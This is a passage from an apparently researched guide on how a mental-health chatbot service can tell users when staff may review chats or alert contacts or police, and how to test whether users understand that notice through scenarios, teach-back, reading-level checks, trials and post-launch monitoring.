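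The opposing view is based on consent. If someone describes a suicide plan because she believes nobody will ever see it, and the company knows that belief is false, she hasn't freely chosen to tell the company's staff. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, calls the sense of privacy that leads many of them to disclose "illusory". On this view, a company that benefits from the illusion without correcting it is treating the user's mistake as consent.

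Deception can also lead to deaths. A woman who learns about the review only when her sister calls may never confide in a chatbot again, and perhaps not in a therapist either. Friends who hear her story may keep quiet too. The company can't act on its policy and keep it secret for long, because every alert reveals it to at least one person. The first view takes into account the people who keep quiet today because of a warning, but not those who will keep quiet next year because they no longer believe any promise of privacy.

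To settle the practical part of the dispute, researchers would need to know how many people hold back because of a clear notice, how often an alert prevents a death, and how many people stop seeking help after an escalation they didn't expect. Nobody has published these figures for a chatbot. Even with all three figures, people could still disagree about whether saving someone's life justifies misleading them.

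Therapists largely agree on warning clients that they may report what they hear, and accept that some will hold back. A therapist can notice when a client goes quiet and gently ask why. But a chatbot company has fewer ways to get the conversation going again, so it has more reason to write the notice well.

The escalation rule may deter people more than the notice does. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* asked people in studies with repeated surveys what would make them comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts. Of the 43 who answered, 23 said they would be fully comfortable only if the researchers dropped certain safety procedures, such as check-ins, visits from the emergency services or hospitalisation. Six wanted detailed information about the procedures, and three said knowing the team would check in made them more comfortable.

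A company worried about silencing people should first ask whether it can make the rule less frightening. One way is to limit when staff call the police and what they tell a contact, as the example service does. Hiding the rule doesn't make it any less frightening to users who find out about it. A company that believes users would stop talking if they understood the rule also has good reason to think they haven't agreed to it.

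### Four schedules compared

A user of the example service who has five sessions a week will have 20 in four weeks. The table shows how many notices she would see in that time, not counting the one at signup. Each notice is assumed to take about 13 seconds to read in full.

| Schedule | Notices in four weeks | Total reading time | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every session | 20 | 4 minutes 20 seconds | She has always had a chance to see the rules that day | She will probably stop reading within days |
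| Weekly | 4 | 52 seconds | It limits forgetting and doesn't depend on detecting risk | It ignores what she is talking about |
| When the policy changes | 0, or 1 if it changes once | 0 or 13 seconds | Each notice tells her something new | It doesn't help if she has forgotten rules that stay the same |
| First sign of risk only | 0, or 1 if the software detects a sign | 0 or 13 seconds | It appears when the rule matters to her | The software makes mistakes, and she may already have said too much |

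Showing the notice every session is easy to defend to a lawyer, since the company can prove that the user was shown it on any given day, but it is the worst choice for keeping her attention. If she stops reading after the third of 20 showings, the other 17 add to the company's records without informing her. They could also make her less likely to read an important change, because it would appear on a card she has learned to dismiss.

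A weekly notice is a reasonable fallback for a company that doesn't trust its detector, perhaps because the detector works badly in some languages. It could also help users who write about risk in ways the detector often misses. But the notice will sometimes appear while a user is writing about something like her father's funeral, and users can start to tune it out after four showings.

A company has to announce policy changes whatever else it does, and the burden is small even if it revises its rules often. OpenAI made five changes between late August 2025 and the end of October 2026, or about one every 12 weeks. Several concerned only teenagers and their parents, so most adults would have needed fewer notices.

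The best combination for the example service is a notice when the policy changes, a reminder at the first sign of risk, and the one-line summary, which stays at the top of the chat. Users will soon stop noticing the summary, but it doesn't interrupt them and they can find it when they want it. In most four-week periods, the user in the table would see at most one extra card.

The company has to define "first" carefully, though. If it means first in each conversation, a woman who mentions suicide in all 20 sessions will see 20 cards, and the most distressed users will see the most cards. If it means first ever, she may see the card in March and have forgotten it when she needs it in November. A workable rule would be to show the card once and repeat it only when a new sign of risk follows a month without one. If she seems to be threatening someone else, she should see the rule about the police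 straight away, even if she saw the card about suicide the day before.

The one-month gap is a guess. Attention recovers after a break, but nobody has measured how long the break should be for a card like this. The company could randomly assign gaps of two, four and eight weeks and compare how long people spend on the card when it returns. It should also keep the helpline number visible, even in the weeks when it doesn't repeat the rules.

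## Testing whether users understood

Reading times can't show whether users understood a notice, so the company has to ask them what they think would happen.

Many companies just have users tick a box marked "I have read and understood this", but a tick mainly shows that someone wanted to get to the next screen. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults a consent text for a minor diagnostic procedure, then asked them eight questions about it and had them rate how well they had understood it. The correlation between people's ratings and their scores was only 0.35, where 1 would mean that both put people in the same order. Those willing to sign the form scored no better than those who weren't. Most people did well on the questions (6.8 out of 8 on average), and the correlation tends to look weaker than it is when scores bunch near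 the top. Even so, a company couldn't use ratings like these to find the users who had misunderstood.

Recall of the wording is a better measure, but it can still mislead. In *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension*, a 2020 experiment with a made-up social network, participants saw a table of who could see, use or sell their data, then filled in the same table. The researchers assumed that anyone who could reproduce such a simple policy had understood it. That assumption is reasonable for a simple table, but not for an escalation notice, because users can repeat the notice without knowing when it applies.

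### Scenarios with a correct answer

A scenario test describes a situation and asks what the service would do. Makers of medicines sold without a prescription already use such tests, because no doctor is there to explain the label. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends questions that make people apply a label, such as whether a pregnant woman called Sally may take the drug. Participants can look at the label while they answer, so the test measures understanding rather than memory. A chatbot company should also start by testing people with the notice in front of them. If they get the scenarios wrong, the wording is at fault, and changing when the notice appears will not fix it.

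These five scenarios cover the example service's rules.

| Scenario | Correct answer | Wrongly expecting secrecy | Wrongly expecting a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| You write that you have been thinking about suicide but have no plan. Who is told? | Nobody. Software shows you a helpline | Not possible here | Staff, your contact or the police hear about it |
| You write that you plan to end your life tonight. You have named your sister as your contact | A staff member reads the chat and may tell your sister that you may be at risk, without showing her the chat | Only software reads it | The police come, or your sister gets the chat |
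| You write about the same plan but have not named a contact | A staff member reads the chat and has nobody to alert | Only software reads it | Staff find a relative, or call the police |
| You write that you will attack your neighbour tonight, and a reviewer believes you | Staff may give the police the relevant messages and your account details, perhaps without warning you | Nobody outside the company hears about it | Your contact gets an alert too |
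| You have written only about your divorce. A court orders the company to hand over those chats | The company's lawyers hand over what the order covers | The company needs your permission | The company hands over all your other chats as well |

The test leaves out the man who is furious with his brother because the right answer depends on a reviewer's judgement. A company could include cases like his if its own reviewers first agreed on the answers. If they disagree, that is a more urgent problem than what users think.

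The FDA advises using multiple-choice questions sparingly and including "I don't know" as an option, so that people don't have to guess. It also warns about options that people pick because they sound responsible, such as "talk to a doctor". On this test, "somebody would make sure you were safe" would be just as tempting. The company could begin with an open question ("What happens next?"), then have people mark each possible recipient as yes, no or don't know, and finally ask them to explain their answers. Someone who correctly says that the sister may hear about the plan, but thinks this is because the two of them share a phone contract, hasn't understood the rule.

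In their study of privacy-policy formats, Méndez and Such guarded against lucky answers by giving the same statements to people who had read OpenAI's policy and people who had read TikTok's. A statement could be true of one company and false of the other. A chatbot company could do something similar by writing a second set of rules for testing, in which staff do call the police about a suicide plan. People who answer from general expectations will give the same answers under both sets of rules, so they can't be right about both.

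### Counting the two errors separately

A user makes a secrecy error when she expects secrecy but escalation is possible. She may then describe a plan she would have kept to herself had she known the rule. The opposite mistake, a report error, is expecting a report or alert that would not follow. It can keep her from mentioning suicidal thoughts at all, or leave her waiting for a rescue that isn't coming.

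Suppose that a company tests two formats and gets these invented results.

| Format | Secrecy errors (user describes a plan) | Report errors (user has thoughts but no plan) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signup screen | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Contextual reminder | 22% | 38% | 30% |

People learned from the reminder that staff read chats about suicide, but many didn't notice that this happens only above a threshold, and now think that any mention of suicide brings in a person. A company that looked only at the average would see no difference.

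The number of users in each situation matters as well. If 300 users a month describe a plan and 10,000 mention suicidal thoughts without one, switching from the signup screen to the reminder would prevent 54 secrecy errors and cause 1,800 report errors. The reminder would be the better choice only if the company thought a secrecy error more than 33 times as bad as a report error. (This assumes that users in distress make the same mistakes as test participants, which is doubtful.)

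The company may be able to avoid this trade-off by rewriting the card. One clinician interviewed for *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, a study of clinicians who treat military-affiliated clients, described telling people that suicidal thoughts don't necessarily mean a trip to hospital. The company could open the card with "Talking about suicidal thoughts does not by itself bring in our staff" and run the test again. Correcting users' errors about reporting could do a lot of good. According to *When the clinician becomes the manager*, nearly half of the clients in the 2018 study on hiding suicidal thoughts from therapists said they would be more open if the threat of consequences were smaller.

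Users who understand the rule may still hold back. *I just held it to myself*, an interview study of people who had been suicidal around the time of a pregnancy, includes a participant who told her therapist about the thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them, because she feared being sent to hospital. Someone like her could answer every test scenario correctly and use that knowledge to avoid saying anything that would trigger a report or escalation.

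### Asking people to explain the notice back

In a method called teach-back, doctors ask patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard, then correct any mistakes. Doctors need it because they tend to overestimate how much patients have taken in. The systematic review *Teach-back* cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, while 57% of the patients could recall it.

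Most people who obtain consent use a weaker check than teach-back, in which participants explain the information in their own words. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they checked that participants understood, but only 35% used teach-back. Most checked by asking whether there were any questions, which misses participants who are confidently wrong because they have nothing to ask.

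The evidence for teach-back is encouraging but limited when applied to chatbot notices. A review of surgical consent, *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, especially those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better than others. A small trial run by surgeons, *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, found that teach-back improved patients' understanding of the risks without making visits much longer. Both papers concern conversations with a doctor, who can hear hesitation and try a different explanation.

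Teach-back is most useful to a chatbot company before launch, in interviews with perhaps 20 people. The interviewer could say, "A friend wants to use this app. What would you tell her about who might see what she writes?" Two people who don't know which draft each participant read would score the answers for secrecy errors and report errors. Participants' phrases may also be better than the designer's. If several say "they'd text my sister", the notice could use those words.

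A live chatbot could ask the same question at signup, but the answers, like users' own questions about escalation, shouldn't trigger a staff review.

### Reading level

The FDA puts the average reading level in the United States at about eighth grade (age 13 or 14) and recommends writing labels at fourth to fifth grade. A common estimate, the Flesch-Kincaid formula, uses only the length of sentences and words:

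grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The 66-word notice written for the example service has four sentences and 87 syllables, which gives a grade of 6.4. If the designer splits the first sentence, which is the longest, after "reads the chat" and starts the next one with "They may ask your chosen contact", the grade falls to 5.1 because the same number of words and syllables is spread over five sentences.

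That was an easy improvement, but the formula doesn't measure meaning. "Your chats are private" scores 0.7, below first grade, and is false on this service. A notice with a low grade is ready for the scenario test but still needs it.

The company should also test people who read poorly, and identify them with a reading test, since the FDA warns that years of education don't reliably indicate reading ability. An interviewer may need to read the questions aloud, because participants who understood the notice could still misread the questions. Distress probably makes reading harder for everyone. A professional interviewed for *Reducing the ‘Silence Between Sessions’*, a 2026 study of digital tools for suicide prevention, wanted very little text in emergency features because people in distress are easily overloaded. Testing only calm participants is therefore likely to overstate how well distressed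 users would understand the notice.

### A trial of four formats

Once the wording works with the notice in view, the company can test which format gets people to take it in. Participants would use a mock version of the example service, following a character called Sam through signup and an evening's chat by sending messages that the researchers have written. Nobody has to type anything about their own life, and everyone reaches the point where Sam first shows a sign of risk. The researchers would randomly assign people to one of five groups:

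- link only, with the rules behind a link at signup
- signup screen, with the notice on its own screen
- contextual reminder, with the notice on the helpline card when Sam first shows a sign of risk
- both the signup screen and the reminder
- no notice

The notice should have the same wording wherever it appears, so that a difference in length can't explain the results. People who get both formats see the notice twice, so if they do best, repetition alone could be the reason.

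The no-notice group lets the researchers subtract what people get right by guessing, as Ebert and colleagues did. Subtracting the same amount from all four formats' scores doesn't change which format scores highest, but it shows whether people learned much from that format. The no-notice group can exist only in a mock app, because on the real service staff might read these users' chats without having told them.

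Everyone would answer the scenarios straight after the chat and again four weeks later. The immediate test favours the reminder, because people saw it a minute or two earlier, while the later test better matches the situation of a user who signed up last month. The researchers should withhold the correct answers until the end. Even then, taking the first test may alert people to what they should think about, so a few hundred extra participants should take only the later one.

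To size the trial, the researchers have to choose one main outcome and the smallest improvement worth detecting. A sensible outcome is a fully correct answer about the suicide plan with a named contact. Suppose that 50% get it right with the link and the company wants to detect a rise to 60%, with an 80% chance of finding it (the power) and a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is

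n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 387.

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, 0.842 from the 80% power, and 0.55 is the average of the two rates. But the trial compares three formats against the link, and any of the three could appear better by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% by three, which raises 1.96 to 2.394 and the number per group to about 517, or 2,585 people in all five groups.

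If half the participants don't return after four weeks, as in the Swedish alcohol trial, the company would have to recruit about 5,170 people to keep the same power in the later test. Those who return may also be more conscientious. Smaller effects require much larger groups. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,565 people per group, even before the correction.

Even the best-performing format in this trial could be inadequate, because if 60% of users answer correctly, four in ten are wrong about the most serious rule. The FDA therefore has companies set a target in advance and counts a label as successful only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the target. With a target of 80% and 517 people, about 84% would have to answer correctly. The FDA also cautions that comprehension tests don't predict behaviour, so a separate study is needed to find out whether users go on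 to disclose less.

### Testing with people who have been suicidal

The notice matters most to people who have had suicidal thoughts, so the tests should include them. NIMH's *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, guidance from the main US funder of mental-health research, cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 13 studies that found no significant harm from assessing people for suicidal thoughts, though researchers and ethics committees often worry that raising the subject will make things worse. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* cites another meta-analysis in which exposure to suicide-related content slightly reduced such thoughts, but adds that most of the procedures studied were fairly mild. Following Sam through a suicidal evening is probably more intense than a questionnaire, so it would be wise to try it with a handful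 of people first, with a clinician available.

In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) ran online discussion groups with 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had had suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks. They paid participants up to $10 for each of eight questions and, as a precaution, excluded people with a recent intense desire to die. Staff removed one post, for invalidating language, and nobody needed a risk assessment. However, staff checked for signs of imminent risk only once a day on business days, so a post on Friday night could have waited until Monday, and participants need to know about a gap like that.

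Marraccini, Middleton and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering With Teens With Past Suicide‐Related Crises*, worked with seven American teenagers whose last emergency visit for a suicidal crisis was at least six months earlier. Each teenager made a safety plan before joining a group and rated their distress from 0 to 10 before and after every meeting. Most ratings didn't change, and no safety problems emerged. With only seven participants, all carefully supported, the study can't show that an unsupervised online test would be equally safe.

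The study's consent form is also a confidentiality notice. The University of Washington's *Participants At Risk of Suicide* requires researchers to tell participants beforehand if they may have to break confidentiality. If a survey is anonymous, researchers must say in the consent form, and again before the survey starts, that they won't be able to identify or contact anyone. The trial above can't be anonymous because the researchers need an address for the four-week test, so they must decide what to do if someone describes their own suicide plan in a free-text box. Participants could then confuse the study's rules with the app's, since they would read in the consent form that researchers may call for help and in Sam's app that staff never call the police about suicide. NIMH suggests exit interviews during the pilot to check how well participants understood the study's approach to risk, and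 those interviews would catch this confusion.

Every participant, whatever their answers, should get a list of crisis services they can reach by phone, text or chat, and should be able to stop partway through. *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults*, the plan for a study with repeated surveys, offers such resources at several points and lets participants ask for a call back. This approach would suit a trial with a second test weeks later. The response should match the risk because, as the University of Washington points out, sending police to someone's home can make a situation worse. At the end, the researchers should make clear that the service was invented, or some participants may believe that their real chatbot follows Sam's rules.

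People who have been suicidal can also help to write the notice and the scenarios. In *Active involvement of people with lived experience of suicide in suicide research*, Krysinska, Ozols and colleagues (2023) asked 44 people with lived experience, including carers and the bereaved, and 29 researchers to rate proposals for involving such people in research. A proposal needed 80% support in both panels, and 96 of 126 reached it, including shared decisions, suitable payment and clear arrangements in case somebody becomes unwell. Having people with lived experience pilot the research measures fell short, with 79.5% support in their own panel and 62.1% among researchers. Piloting a confidentiality notice with them still seems worthwhile, because they are the most likely to spot a sentence that would have made them close the app.

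Advisers can have less protection than research participants. *Evaluating the impact of patient and carer involvement in suicide and self‐harm* notes that advisers' work, unlike research participation, doesn't routinely go through formal ethics review. The company should offer advisers the same support as participants and pay them for any time off they need afterwards.

### Checks after launch

The *COVI White Paper* (2020) described how a proposed Covid contact-tracing app would keep testing its privacy information after release, by tracking how many users dropped out at each layer, quizzing a random sample, and revising the text in response. This was only a plan, but a chatbot company could copy it cheaply. Quizzing 400 randomly chosen users a month would estimate the share who answer correctly to within about five percentage points, if most of them replied.

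The company should break down drop-off at the notice by screen and by language. A sudden rise in one language often means a bad translation. The company should also count how many users name, change or remove a contact, and how many do so just after seeing the reminder. If few users have named a contact, the company can present some of those who haven't with the scenario in which there is no contact, to find out whether they chose this knowingly or think that staff would find a relative.

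Complaints after an escalation are the most informative check because they come from people who suffered the consequences of a misunderstanding, but they are also the rarest. For each one, the company should record which version of the notice the user saw, when they saw it, and whether the complaint reflects the secrecy error ("I didn't know you would do this") or the report error ("I thought somebody would come"). Many users won't complain, so somebody should also ask a sample of users whose conversations were escalated whether the escalation surprised them, some weeks later, when they are safe.

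The company can add the five scenarios to its regular tests of the chatbot's answers. These tests should use scripted questions, because using real chats in which users asked about confidentiality would require staff to read them, and the example service's rules don't allow that.

When a rule changes, companies have to test users' understanding again, as the FDA expects when a drug's label changes substantially. They need to test existing users separately from new ones and include the old rule as one of the wrong answers. For example, if staff began sending contacts a summary of the chat, a long-standing user might still answer that her sister would see none of it. The company would then know that she remembered the old notice correctly but that its announcement of the change had not reached her.
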